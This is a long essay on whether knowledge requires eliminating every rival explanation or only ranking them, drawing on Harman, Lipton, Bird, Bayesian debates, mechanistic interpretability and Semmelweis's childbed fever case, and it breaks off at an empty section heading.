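# Whether knowledge requires ruling out all rival explanations or only preferring the best one

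## Two standards for accepting an explanation

Inference to the best explanation means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals do. Doctors reason this way when they infer a disease from symptoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the discovery of Neptune as another example. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was found to stray from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each inferred that there was an eighth planet. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning in *The inference to the best explanation* (1965). Philosophers still disagree about whether it is enough to find the rival explanations worse, or whether the reasoner has to show that they are false, at least before claiming to know the conclusion.

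Harman described the inference in three sentences, which Dellsén (2024) quotes in full in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*. Harman first describes inferring that a hypothesis is true from the fact that it would explain the evidence. He then notes that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, so one must be able to "reject all such alternative hypotheses" before the inference is justified. He concludes that one infers the truth of a hypothesis from the premise that it would explain the evidence "better" than any other would.

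The second and third sentences set different standards. The second requires *ranking*, which means comparing rival explanations and preferring the best without refuting the others. A committee does this when it picks the best of five applicants without showing that the other four could not do the job. The third requires *elimination*, which means showing by evidence that a rival explanation is false, as a court does when it rejects an alibi.

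Harman's readers have interpreted the passage both ways. Dellsén finds the real proposal in the last sentence, where the best explanation is the one that is better than the alternatives. He considers this an improvement on earlier accounts of scientific reasoning, which gave no way to choose between two theories that both fit the data. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, emphasizes the middle sentence. On his reading, a rival undermines one's justification until it is eliminated, so Harman required its elimination because he was interested in justified inferences.

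What Harman requires depends on what he means by "reject". If rejecting a hypothesis only means declining to believe it, then anyone who believes the best explanation has already rejected its rivals. Harman's sentences are then consistent with each other, but the requirement to reject adds nothing to the comparison. If rejecting a hypothesis means showing that it is false, the considerations Harman goes on to list will seldom be enough. He mentions simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how far it avoids ad hoc assumptions, but a complicated or implausible explanation can still be true. Harman had little reason to settle which meaning he intended because, as Aizawa notes, his main aim was to show that generalising from observed cases to all cases is a special case of inference to the best explanation, and he described the inference itself only in passing.

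### A lamp that stays dark

Ruth presses the switch on her desk lamp one evening, but the lamp stays dark. The bulb may have blown, the fuse for the room may have tripped, or the plug may have worked loose from the wall. The cause may also be something else, such as a break in the cable. She remembers that the bulb is old and that it flickered the night before.

If ranking is enough, Ruth can reach a conclusion from her chair. A blown bulb would explain the darkness, and a bulb near the end of its life would explain the flicker as well. A tripped fuse would explain the darkness and leave the flicker unexplained. A loose plug could account for both, though she would have to suppose that somebody had knocked it, and she recalls nothing of the kind. The bulb offers the best explanation she can think of, so she concludes that it has blown. (How probable the evidence makes that conclusion is a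 further matter.)

If she needs elimination, she has to test the rival explanations. She turns on the ceiling light, which runs off the same fuse, and it works, so the fuse has not tripped. She pushes the plug firmly into the socket and the lamp stays dark, so the plug was not loose. "Something else" is harder to rule out, because she cannot look for a fault she has not thought of. She can narrow it down by fitting a new bulb and changing nothing else. If the lamp now lights, the cable is sound, and so is every other part that a working bulb depends on, including parts she never considered. Even then, the old bulb may only have been loose in its thread. She screws it back in tightly, and if the lamp stays dark, she has ruled that out too.

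A person can meet either standard without using the other. While still in her chair, Ruth has ranked the explanations but eliminated none. If the new bulb had stayed dark too, her tests might have led her to conclude that the cable was broken, an explanation she would have ranked last an hour earlier. It would then be the best explanation only in the sense that no others were left. Bird calls an inference to the one explanation that the evidence has not ruled out "Holmesian", after Sherlock Holmes, in *Eliminative Abduction*.

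In science, the choice of standard can determine how long a question stays open. In Dellsén's example, researchers found that lung cancer was more common among smokers, and most scientists eventually inferred that smoking causes it. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in 1959 that the cancer might instead produce an irritation that leads people to smoke. A scientist who ranks explanations may accept that smoking causes cancer once Fisher's proposal looks clearly worse, while one who requires elimination has to find evidence against Fisher's proposal and every other serious rival. Aizawa remarks that this can take many experiments, with different experiments ruling out different rivals, so a hypothesis may become justified long after it is first proposed.

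### Explanations, rivals and inferences

An explanation answers a why-question, such as Ruth's question of why the lamp is dark. A *potential explanation* is a hypothesis that would answer the question if it were true. The blown bulb, the tripped fuse and the loose plug are all potential explanations, and both kinds of reasoning are ways of looking for the actual explanation among them.

*Rival* explanations would each explain the same fact but cannot all be true. Dellsén illustrates this with two theories of why a burning object goes out in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier held that burning things combine with oxygen, which a vacuum lacks. According to an older theory, they give off a substance called phlogiston, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. Other explanations of the same fact are compatible. Opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to cause sleep, and also because of its molecular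 structure. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, observes that a scientist may accept both explanations, though the first gives hardly any understanding. Ruth's hypotheses are rivals only if each names the *sole* fault that keeps the lamp dark, since a bulb can blow and a fuse can trip on the same evening.

An inference is *deductive* if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, and *non-deductive* if the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry have ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then someone sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. This inference is non-deductive, and it can be undermined by learning that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. Adding a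 premise cannot undermine a deductive inference.

Ruth's inference from her chair is non-deductive throughout. When she rules out the other explanations, her last step is deductive. She reasons that the fault is in the bulb, the fuse, the plug or the cable, and that it is not in the last three, so it is in the bulb. But her reasons for accepting those premises are non-deductive. Her list may be incomplete, and the ceiling light may run off a different fuse from the one she has in mind.

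### Justified belief and knowledge

A belief is justified when the person who holds it has good enough grounds for it. A justified belief can still be false, in which case it is not knowledge. If the bulb still works, Ruth does not know that it has blown, however good her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Few philosophers now think these conditions are enough. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, and others have produced many more.

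In one example, James sits on a park bench, sees what looks like a dog in a field, and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a prototype robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, and he has never heard of such machines. A real dog happens to be hidden from him a few feet away. His belief is true, and it is justified because he formed it by looking in the ordinary way. Yet he seems not to know that a dog is there, because he is right only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers, from Bertrand Russell onward, who deny that a luckily true belief is knowledge.

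James's case shows that knowledge requires more than justification and truth, but it does not settle whether the missing requirement is ruling out rival explanations. James had not ruled out that he was seeing a robot, which was the actual explanation of his experience. But someone who sees a real dog in an ordinary park could not tell it from a perfect robot either, and most people would say that this person knows a dog is there.

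Some years after his article, Harman (1973) made ruling out rival explanations a condition of knowledge. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a selection from his book *Thought*, he describes a passer-by who finds a man called Omar lying in the street with his head cut off and infers that Omar is dead. It is just conceivable that doctors have joined Omar's head and body with special tubes and that he is alive. Harman holds that someone who cannot rule this out does not know that Omar is dead. But the passer-by dismisses the tubes largely because the story is too complicated and raises too many questions, such as why nobody can see them and why the doctors did not operate in a hospital. This is closer to ranking the explanations than to refuting one of them, and anyone who expects elimination to rest on evidence against the rival will think that Harman has made it too easy. As a safeguard,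 Harman adds that if a possibility the passer-by ruled out turns out to be true, the passer-by did not know that Omar was dead, even if he was.

*Fallibilism* is the view that a person can know something without being certain of it, on grounds that do not guarantee its truth. Lipton makes a related point about inference when he says that Sherlock Holmes is right to conclude from fingerprints and bloodstains that Moriarty committed the crime, even though someone else could have done it. A fallibilist goes further and allows that, if Moriarty is guilty, Holmes may *know* it. Fallibilism is compatible with either standard. Ruth's evidence that the fuse has not tripped is itself fallible, and if elimination required certainty, hardly anyone would ever eliminate an explanation outside logic and mathematics. A defender of elimination can therefore ask Ruth for evidence against the fuse explanation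 without asking for proof.

### Inferring what a neural network does

The same choice between ranking and elimination arises in research on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance a text coded as numbers into a prediction of the next word. It computes in layers. In a typical layer, each of many units multiplies numbers from the previous layer by factors called *weights*, adds up the products and applies one more simple operation to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The networks behind current chatbots also contain *attention heads*, many of which work in parallel in each layer. For each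 position in a text, a head computes how much information to bring over from other positions, usually earlier ones, and adds that information to the activations at that position.

*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to find out which algorithm a trained network runs and where in the network it runs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey the field's reported findings in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Early work often singled out individual units whose activations matched a recognisable visual concept. Later researchers looked for *features*, which are patterns of activation, often spread over many units, that represent a property of the input. Others describe *circuits*, the parts of a network's computation that they think produce a given behaviour. One such circuit is a set of interacting attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause,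 such as "Ben" in "Anna gave Ben the key".

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network exactly, repeat any run, alter any number, and deduce the output from the weights and an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. But a complete list of the numbers is not yet an account of the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that to understand the computation, researchers have to posit features to explain what they can observe, much as physicists posit subatomic particles. A claim that a network runs a certain algorithm is therefore a potential explanation of its behaviour, and it can have rivals.

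Suppose a network correctly adds any two two-digit numbers. It may add digit by digit and carry, or it may have stored all 8,100 answers in a table. The outputs are the same either way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. Experiments on the network's internals help, but Hu and colleagues warn that the effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of what a component does. If switching off certain units causes mistakes, those units matter for addition, but they may hold either the carried digit or part of the table.

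In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong. This requirement applies to the explanation a researcher favours and does not settle what to do with its rivals. A researcher who ranks explanations might accept the carrying algorithm because it is simpler than a table of 8,100 entries. A researcher who wants to eliminate rivals would first look for an experiment where the two hypotheses predict different results, such as altering the supposed carry inside the network and checking whether the tens digit of the answer changes.

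## Choosing the best of the available explanations

Harman did not say where the competing hypotheses come from and said little about what makes one better than another. Lipton's account, the most influential since Harman's, covers both questions by dividing the inference into two stages. People first think of a limited number of plausible explanations, then rank them and infer the one at the top.

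### Lipton's two stages

Bird describes both stages as filters. The first excludes explanations too implausible to consider. In *Inference to the Best Explanation – An Overview*, Frank Cabrera imagines finding one bottle missing from a six-pack in his refrigerator and inferring that his wife drank it. A burglary by beer-loving aliens would also explain the missing bottle, but hardly anyone would consider it. We exclude such explanations using background knowledge, which can mislead us. When Albert Einstein proposed in 1905 that light consists of particles, most physicists rejected the idea for about twenty years because they thought only a wave theory could explain refraction and interference.

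At the second stage, people rank the remaining explanations by what Lipton calls *loveliness*, or how much understanding an explanation would give if it were true. *Likeliness* is how probable the explanation is, given the evidence. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep gives a very likely explanation but not a lovely one. Lipton needs the distinction because he treats loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Advising people to infer the likeliest explanation would do little to help them find it.

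An explanation can rank first and still not deserve belief. Bird draws two conditions from Lipton's account. The best explanation must be significantly better than its nearest rival, and it must, on its own, explain enough evidence well enough. If Ruth remembered that someone had vacuumed around the plug that afternoon, the loose plug would explain the dark lamp almost as well as the blown bulb, and she should have little confidence in either. An explanation fails the second condition if it explains a large body of evidence weakly, or only a small part of it well.

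Even a clear lead over the runner-up may not be enough when there are many rivals. If the best explanation has a probability of 40 per cent and three others have 20 per cent each, it is still more likely to be false than true. Dellsén uses the origin of life as an example. The best explanation is arguably that life began with self-replicating RNA, but several plausible rivals start from other nucleic acids. He suggests inferring only what the leading explanations have in common, which in this case is that life began with some nucleic acid.

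### What makes an explanation better

Lipton says little about what it is for one hypothesis to give more understanding than another, which makes loveliness hard to measure. Most philosophers follow Harman and judge explanations by a list of *explanatory virtues*. Dellsén gives these five as among the most widely discussed:

| Virtue | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How many different phenomena the hypothesis would explain | A blown bulb explains both the dark lamp and the earlier flicker |
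| Parsimony | How few new things, or kinds of thing, it posits | The loose plug needs an unknown person who knocked it |
| Unification | How far it brings together facts that seemed unrelated | Newton's theory covers falling apples and orbiting planets |
| Plausibility | How well it fits what one already takes oneself to know | Old bulbs often fail |
| Analogy | How similar its explanations are to established ones | The last three dark lamps in the flat had blown bulbs |

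Other lists add testability, fruitfulness for research, elegance of formulation and freedom from ad hoc assumptions. Some of these make a theory more useful without making it more likely to be true. Testability makes a theory easier to check but no more likely to pass the test. Elegance cannot raise a theory's probability either, since a clumsy restatement of the theory would be true in exactly the same circumstances.

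The virtues can also conflict, as when one hypothesis explains more and another posits less. Samir Okasha has argued that to reach an overall verdict, scientists then need to know how much better one hypothesis does on each virtue, not just which one does better.

Lipton thought that judgements of loveliness and judgements based on the virtues would usually agree. In *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, Elliott (2021) argues that they often do not. One of Elliott's examples is our ability to see very distant stars. The accepted explanation is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has always travelled at the same speed. A creationist explanation is that the universe is at most 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Either explanation, if true, would make it understandable that we see the stars, so Elliott counts them as equally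 lovely. But the creationist explanation is less plausible and more ad hoc. If Elliott is right about this case, the list of virtues is a better guide than loveliness.

### Why a better explanation should be likelier

Lipton himself named two worries about using loveliness as a guide to truth. "Hungerford's objection" is named after the novelist Margaret Hungerford, who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. If loveliness depends on the judge's taste, it may have nothing to do with truth. "Voltaire's objection" recalls Dr Pangloss, the character in *Candide* who believes that he lives in the best of all possible worlds. Even if everyone agreed about which explanations are lovely, our world might not be one in which those explanations are true.

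Bird reports a reply to both objections that draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Scientists learn what a good explanation looks like from *exemplars*, the model solutions in their field, and judge new explanations by their similarity to these, so the standard is more than personal taste. They choose exemplars largely for having solved problems that other approaches could not. If a successful exemplar contains a good deal of truth, explanations modelled on it should do better than chance. The standard then depends partly on what the world is like, and nobody has to assume that the world matches a standard chosen in advance.

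The reply shows how goodness and truth *could* go together, which Bird thinks is all it has to show. It leaves open whether successful exemplars contain much truth. Critics of the link between virtue and truth point out that Newton's law of gravitation and Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light were once among the best-established theories in physics, but physicists have since replaced both with substantially different ones.

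For scope, there is also an argument from probability. Write Pr(A | B) for the probability of A on the assumption that B is true. Suppose that hypothesis H1 explains one fact, E1, while H2 explains both E1 and another fact, E2. Suppose also that the hypotheses are equally probable at the outset and make E1 equally probable. After both facts are known, H2 is more probable than H1 exactly when

Pr(E2 | H2 and E1) > Pr(E2 | H1 and E1).

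Dellsén illustrates this with Charles Darwin's argument for natural selection. Regions separated by oceans have different species, and a human hand and a bat's wing have similar bones. The hypothesis that God created species separately for each region explains the first fact but gives no reason to expect the second. Natural selection explains both, because species with a common ancestor inherit a common anatomy. The facts' being of different kinds matters because if the second were just another example of the first, the first would lead us to expect it whichever hypothesis was true, and explaining it would add hardly any support for natural selection.

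The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation, would accept the mathematics, but he holds that the rules of probability do not oblige anyone to accept the inequality, even when only H2 explains E2. A person could assign the probabilities the other way round without contradicting herself. That is correct, but rejecting the argument on this ground has a serious drawback, since the rules of probability alone also permit someone to expect the sun not to rise tomorrow.

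Parsimony is harder to defend. If two hypotheses are identical except that one posits an extra entity, the one without it is more probable, because it is true whenever the other is true and in some further cases. But real rivals seldom differ in this way. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, put the Earth at the centre, and was not Copernicus's astronomy with extra parts. Scientists also do not always prefer the more parsimonious theory. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought parsimony useful in physics but dangerous in biology.

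Such differences between fields suggest that what makes an explanation likely depends on the subject. Lange (2022) argues that a hypothesis can gain credibility because it would explain a fact in the same way that related facts turned out to be explained. If the electronic devices in a house have nearly always failed because of a single faulty component, that is a reason to suspect a single fault when the remote control stops working. Someone whose devices usually failed in several places at once would have reason to expect a more complicated explanation. On this view, experience shows which kind of explanation to prefer, so no fixed list of virtues is needed.

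Van Fraassen has a further objection, which applies to virtues in general. A virtuous theory tends to say more about the world, which gives it more ways to be false. Mckay, in *Explanatory virtues and reasons for belief*, replies that the same reasoning would show, absurdly, that fitting the data never confirms a theory. The objection also treats a theory and a part of that theory as competing explanations. Newton's theory is less probable than the part of it that concerns planets alone, but nobody has to choose between them.

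### A reason to test a hypothesis or a reason to believe it

Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, thinks that when a hypothesis would explain a great deal, this gives scientists a reason to *pursue* it but no reason to accept it. They pursue it by looking for evidence that separates it from its rivals. On this view, Ruth has good reason to fetch a new bulb before she takes the cable apart, but she should not yet conclude that the old bulb has blown.

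Woodward supports this view by comparing explanation with prediction. A good predictive hypothesis has to be accurate, but people also prefer precise predictions to vague ones, and methods that need little information to methods that need a lot. So we can ask how valuable a predictive hypothesis would be *if* it were accurate, before we know whether it is. Woodward's 2024 draft of the same paper gives the example of a method for predicting diabetes, cancer or schizophrenia from just a few genes. Such a method would be extremely useful, but that is no reason to think it would work. In fact, the genetic influence on these diseases typically comes from a very large number of genes, each with a small effect.

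Woodward calls the bad reasoning "Inference to the Best Predictor", and he thinks that inference to the best explanation involves the same mistake. If a hypothesis would explain well if it were true, that shows what we would gain from its truth, but we need separate evidence that it is true.

The comparison is most damaging to loveliness in Lipton's sense, because loveliness is also a benefit we receive only if the hypothesis is true. It is less damaging to scope and plausibility, which depend on how a hypothesis fits the evidence and what we already know. Woodward notes that statisticians have connected some precise measures of simplicity with success in predicting new data, though only under specific assumptions about where the data come from. A defender of ranking can likewise claim that an explanatory virtue is a sign of truth wherever our background knowledge connects the two. But then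 explanation may add no support beyond what the background knowledge already provides.

### Whether explaining the evidence adds to the evidence

Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013), turn this suspicion into a precise claim. They work with the Bayesian theory of evidence, named after Thomas Bayes, on which an observation O supports a hypothesis H if Pr(H | O) is higher than Pr(H). Let EXPL be the statement that H would explain O if both were true. Roche and Sober claim that

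Pr(H | O and EXPL) = Pr(H | O).

Once we have taken O into account, learning that H would explain O should not make us any more confident in H. They say that O "screens off" EXPL from H.

Roche and Sober's main example is about smoking. Suppose that in a large survey of people over fifty, 20 per cent had smoked heavily before that age, but among those who later got lung cancer, 70 per cent had. Joe Camel, who was not in the survey, gets lung cancer after fifty, so the probability that he had been a heavy smoker rises from 0.2 to 0.7. We then learn that if he did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober think it clear that the probability should stay at 0.7, because we already know from the survey how common heavy smokers are among people with lung cancer.

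Fisher also suggested that a gene might give people both a desire to smoke and a tendency to develop lung cancer. On that hypothesis, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer, but the survey figures could be the same as if it did. Roche and Sober do not conclude that the evidence can never separate Fisher's hypothesis from the view that smoking causes cancer. Getting people to stop smoking should reduce the number of cancers if smoking is the cause, but not if a gene is responsible for both.

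Kevin McCain and Ted Poston accept the equation for cases like Joe's, where there are good frequency data. But in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, they argue that explanations can matter to our evidence in another way, by making a probability more *resilient*, or less likely to change when new evidence comes in. They imagine an urn of a thousand "x-spheres". Sally knows that x-spheres explode if red and blue ones are stored in unequal numbers, but Tom does not. Sally and Tom watch someone draw ten, five of them blue, and both give the next draw a probability of 0.5 of being blue. The ten spheres go back into the urn, and the next ten drawn are all blue. Tom should now change his estimate considerably, while Sally should keep hers, because she can explain why the probability is 0.5.

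Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, answer that Sally's estimate is more stable because she knows about the explosions, and that also having an explanation makes no difference once she knows this. They add that the example changes the subject. Their claim was about whether a hypothesis gains support from explaining O, whereas Sally's explanation steadies her confidence that the next sphere will be blue. McCain and Poston also object that one example about smoking cannot establish a general rule. They say Newton's theory gains support from its ability to explain the orbits of the planets, though there are no data on how often such theories are true. Roche and Sober reply that the theory is supported because it *implies* the orbits, and that calling this an explanation adds no further support.

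Roche and Sober have the better argument about the urn, but their equation leaves room for explanation to play a role earlier. As Dellsén observes, judgements about explanation may help to settle what Pr(H | O) should be. The equation would then hold because Pr(H | O) already reflected those judgements. Joe's probability comes from a survey, but Ruth has no survey of dark lamps and may have to judge how probable a blown bulb is partly by how well it would explain what she has seen. Roche and Sober object that we cannot tell before observing anything whether a hypothesis will prove explanatory, since heavy smoking explains a good deal if Joe gets cancer and much less if he does not. This is a problem for using explanation to settle Pr(H), but less of one for Pr(H | O), where we already suppose that the observation has been made.

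### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen considered a more direct way of fitting explanation into Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians hold that someone who learns E, and nothing else, should change the probability of H to the value that Pr(H | E) had before. If explanation is to make a difference, van Fraassen reasoned, the best explanation has to receive something extra. Writing Pr' for the new probability, the rule would be

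Pr'(H) = Pr(H | E) + b,

where b is a bonus for explaining E best. The rivals have to lose the same amount between them, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Van Fraassen set out this rule in order to reject it, and argued that anyone who follows it can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

Suppose Ruth has not yet looked closely at the bulb. She thinks there is an even chance of finding a dark smudge on the glass, and that if there is one, the probability that the bulb has blown is 0.6. She also plans to add a bonus of 0.1 to this probability if she finds a smudge, because a blown bulb would explain it best. A bookmaker who knows her plan pays her £60 for a ticket that obliges her to pay him £100 if the bulb has blown. They agree to cancel this sale if there is no smudge. She also bets him £5, at even odds, that there is a smudge. If she finds one, her probability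 that the bulb has blown rises to 0.7, and he sells her a ticket for £70 that pays her £100 if it has.

Each of these bets is fair by Ruth's own probabilities at the time, but together they guarantee that she loses £5. If there is a smudge, the two tickets cancel out whether or not the bulb has blown. She has sold one for £60 and bought the other for £70, and the £5 she wins on the smudge reduces her £10 loss to £5. If there is no smudge, the sale is off and she loses £5 on the side bet. She could have worked this out before she started. Had she planned to keep to 0.6, the second ticket would have cost her £60 and these bets would not have guaranteed a loss. Van Fraassen takes the certain loss to show that her plan for changing her mind conflicts with her own present judgements, even if she never meets a bookmaker.

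Igor Douven, the main defender of the bonus, accepts that it exposes people to such bets but thinks it may be worth using anyway. His version of the rule multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the evidence, adds a bonus b to the result for the best explanation, and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. For Ruth, the figures before the bonus are 0.3 for a blown bulb and 0.2 for everything else. A bonus of 0.1 raises the first figure to 0.4, which becomes about 0.67 after scaling, compared with 0.6 under the ordinary Bayesian rule.

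Dellsén describes computer simulations in which Douven tested his rule. Artificial agents toss a coin repeatedly to estimate its bias. Their hypotheses might be that the chance of heads is 0 per cent, 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on, and the bonus goes to whichever hypothesis is closest to the proportion of heads so far. After 681 heads in 1,000 tosses, that would be 70 per cent. Douven measured how soon the agents gave the true hypothesis a probability above a high threshold, such as 0.9 or 0.99. Agents who used the bonus tended to reach the threshold much faster than agents who followed the Bayesian rule, but they also gave high probabilities to false hypotheses more often.

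The simulations show that a rule that loses bets can still have practical advantages, especially where an early answer is worth some extra risk. They are weaker evidence about science. With a coin, it is obvious which hypothesis fits best and easy to toss again, so an agent who has become confident too early will soon have the evidence to correct the mistake. A scientist may have to design a new experiment to get more evidence, and has to judge the best explanation by virtues that nobody knows how to combine. The rarity of dishonest bookmakers also doesn't answer every form of the objection. Richard Pettigrew has argued, without mentioning bets, that people who follow the Bayesian rule can expect their probabilities to be more accurate.

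Most defenders of ranking do without the bonus. Okasha gives the example of a doctor who examines an injured child and prefers a torn ligament to a pulled muscle as the explanation. She reasons that children of that age often tear ligaments and rarely pull muscles, and that the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. The first reason makes a torn ligament more probable before the examination, and the second makes the symptoms more probable if the ligament is torn. Both therefore enter the ordinary Bayesian calculation, so no bonus is needed. Henderson (2014), in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, likewise argues that van Fraassen has not shown Bayesian and explanatory reasoning to be incompatible. On her view, better explanations are more probable under independently reasonable assumptions about the starting probabilities.

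### Ranking as the basis of justified belief

Some philosophers think that justified belief in general is based on comparing explanations. This view is called *explanationism*. *Undaunted Explanationism* (McCain 2017) defends it as the view that justification depends on explanatory considerations. One of the main arguments for it starts from Harman's claim that generalising from observed cases is a form of inference to the best explanation. If he is right, even the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow rests on a comparison of explanations.

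The same idea covers much of what we learn from other people. When a neighbour tells Ruth that the power is on next door, she may believe him because the best explanation of his saying so is that he has seen his lights working. William Lycan, a leading explanationist, gives a general schema for this inference, which Cabrera quotes. In this schema, if certain facts need explaining, a hypothesis explains them, and no available competitor explains them as well, then the hypothesis is true. In another version, Lycan concludes only that the hypothesis is probably true. Neither version requires refuting the competitors.

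Poston applies the comparison to whole systems of belief. According to the definition quoted in Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of his 2014 book, a person is justified in believing something if it belongs to an explanatory system that is sufficiently virtuous and more virtuous than any competitor. He judges systems by how little they disturb existing beliefs, how much they explain and how simple they are. The advantage is that Ruth does not need a separate explanation for each belief, because her beliefs about bulbs, fuses and neighbours can support one another as parts of a single account of the world.

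T. Ryan Byerly and Kraig Martin argue that good explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification. Ruth may be justified in believing that a new bulb will light tomorrow, even though a future event does not explain anything she has observed. An explanationist can answer that the belief follows from her best explanation of why the lamp is dark now. Byerly and Martin also describe a detective whose best available explanation of a crime is a good one, but who has reason to think she may not have seen all the relevant evidence. They hold that she is not justified in believing the explanation. This case is harder for the explanationist, because the explanation may be excellent and her only doubt is about how much of the evidence she has.

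## Refuting every rival but one

A detective who fears that she has not seen all the evidence can look for more. If what she finds contradicts every explanation she was considering except one, she no longer has to judge which is best. Bird calls this Holmesian reasoning, or inference to the only explanation, and sets it out as an argument from three premises. E is the fact that needs explaining, and h1 to hn are the hypotheses that might explain it.

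- *Determinism*: E has an explanation.
- *Selection*: only h1, …, hn could explain E.
- *Falsification*: the evidence has shown that h1, …, hn−1 are false.
- *Conclusion*: hn explains E.

The argument is deductive, like the last step of Ruth's tests on her lamp. It doesn't require comparing the hypotheses for simplicity or scope, and the remaining hypothesis can be one that seemed very unlikely at first. If hn starts with a probability of 1 per cent and its rivals share the other 99, hn rises to 100 per cent once the evidence has reduced every rival to zero.

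All the risk therefore lies in the premises, and small doubts about them add up. If the three premises are independent and a reasoner is 90 per cent sure of each, the probability that all three are true is only about 73 per cent.

Determinism can fail because some facts have no explanation. According to Bird, nothing explains why a radioactive nucleus decayed when it did, though physicists can explain why it had a certain chance of decaying. Statistical facts can also be accidents. About 12 per cent of people are left-handed, and Bird imagines a lecture audience in which 16 per cent are. In an audience of 50, that means eight left-handers instead of the expected six, a difference that chance often produces. Chance would almost never produce the same percentage in an audience of 5,000, where it would mean 800 left-handers instead of the expected 600.

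Selection is more controversial because the true explanation may be missing from the list. Bird replies that the list need not include remote possibilities. Falsification also has critics, though it looks the safest of the three premises. A medical case shows what is needed to satisfy it.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis became an assistant at the Vienna General Hospital in 1846. The hospital had two maternity wards, with medical students working in Division I and midwives in Division II. In some years up to a sixth of the women caught childbed fever, which was almost always fatal. From 1841 to 1846 mortality was 9.92 per cent in Division I and 3.88 per cent in Division II.

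Bird separates the question of why women get childbed fever at all from the question of why more of them died of it in Division I. Most of Semmelweis's evidence concerned the difference between the wards. A condition that both wards shared might contribute to the disease, but it could not explain why one ward was worse. Semmelweis began with five main hypotheses about the difference, and he had evidence against each.

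| Proposed cause of the higher mortality in Division I | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Overcrowding | Division II was more crowded, because women tried to avoid Division I |
| Epidemic influences and climate | Both wards were exposed to them |
| Rough examinations by students | Childbirth itself did far more injury, and midwives were hardly gentler; keeping out foreign students, whom Semmelweis thought the roughest, changed nothing |
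| Fear of the priest who walked through the ward to reach dying women | The priest took another route, and mortality did not fall |
| Giving birth lying on the back | Women in Division I gave birth on their sides, and mortality did not fall |

The difference was too large, and had lasted too long over too many births, for chance to be a serious explanation.

In 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka was wounded during a post-mortem examination and died with the same symptoms as the women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis had overlooked that the students, unlike the midwives, came to the ward after dissecting corpses, and Kolletschka's death drew his attention to it. He could not change the students' timetable, but he could make them wash their hands in chlorinated water before they examined anyone. From 1847 to 1858 mortality was 3.57 per cent in Division I and 3.05 per cent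 in Division II, so the gap had shrunk from about six percentage points to about half a point.

Mortality also fell a little in Division II, so other conditions in the hospital may have improved. But an improvement that affected both wards would not have closed the gap in mortality between them, which is why the second ward is so important to the argument.

Lipton used the Semmelweis case as his main illustration of inference to the best explanation. Bird points out that Lipton never says what made the successful hypothesis lovelier than the others. Semmelweis did not need to judge whether the priest was a less lovely explanation of the deaths than the students' hands, because he could reroute the priest and count the deaths.

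### Something on the students' hands

Semmelweis concluded that the students were infecting women with "cadaveric matter", material from the corpses they had dissected. Bird divides this into two claims. The broader is that the students infected the women when they examined them, with "infection" meaning only that some material passed from one body to another. The narrower is that the material came from corpses. Bird thinks the evidence established the broader claim but not the narrower one.

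When the students washed their hands in chlorinated water and the deaths fell, Semmelweis learned that the cause was something on their hands that the water removed. It was very likely connected with the dissecting room, since this was what set the students apart from the midwives. But the result did not establish the narrower claim that matter from corpses caused the fever, because washing would also have removed anything else the students' hands picked up there. That claim was false as it stood, and physicians now attribute the fever to bacteria.

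Semmelweis further weakened his argument by trying to attribute every case of childbed fever to cadaveric matter. The midwives in Division II did not dissect corpses, yet more than 3 per cent of the women there died. He proposed that these women had infected themselves through decaying matter inside their own bodies. If so, women who gave birth at home should have infected themselves about as often, but only about 0.5 per cent of them died. Bird suggests that this is partly why Semmelweis's colleagues resisted his ideas. He argued hard for the claim about every case, which his evidence supported less well, when he could have defended a more modest claim that it supported conclusively.

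### Removing many rivals with one comparison

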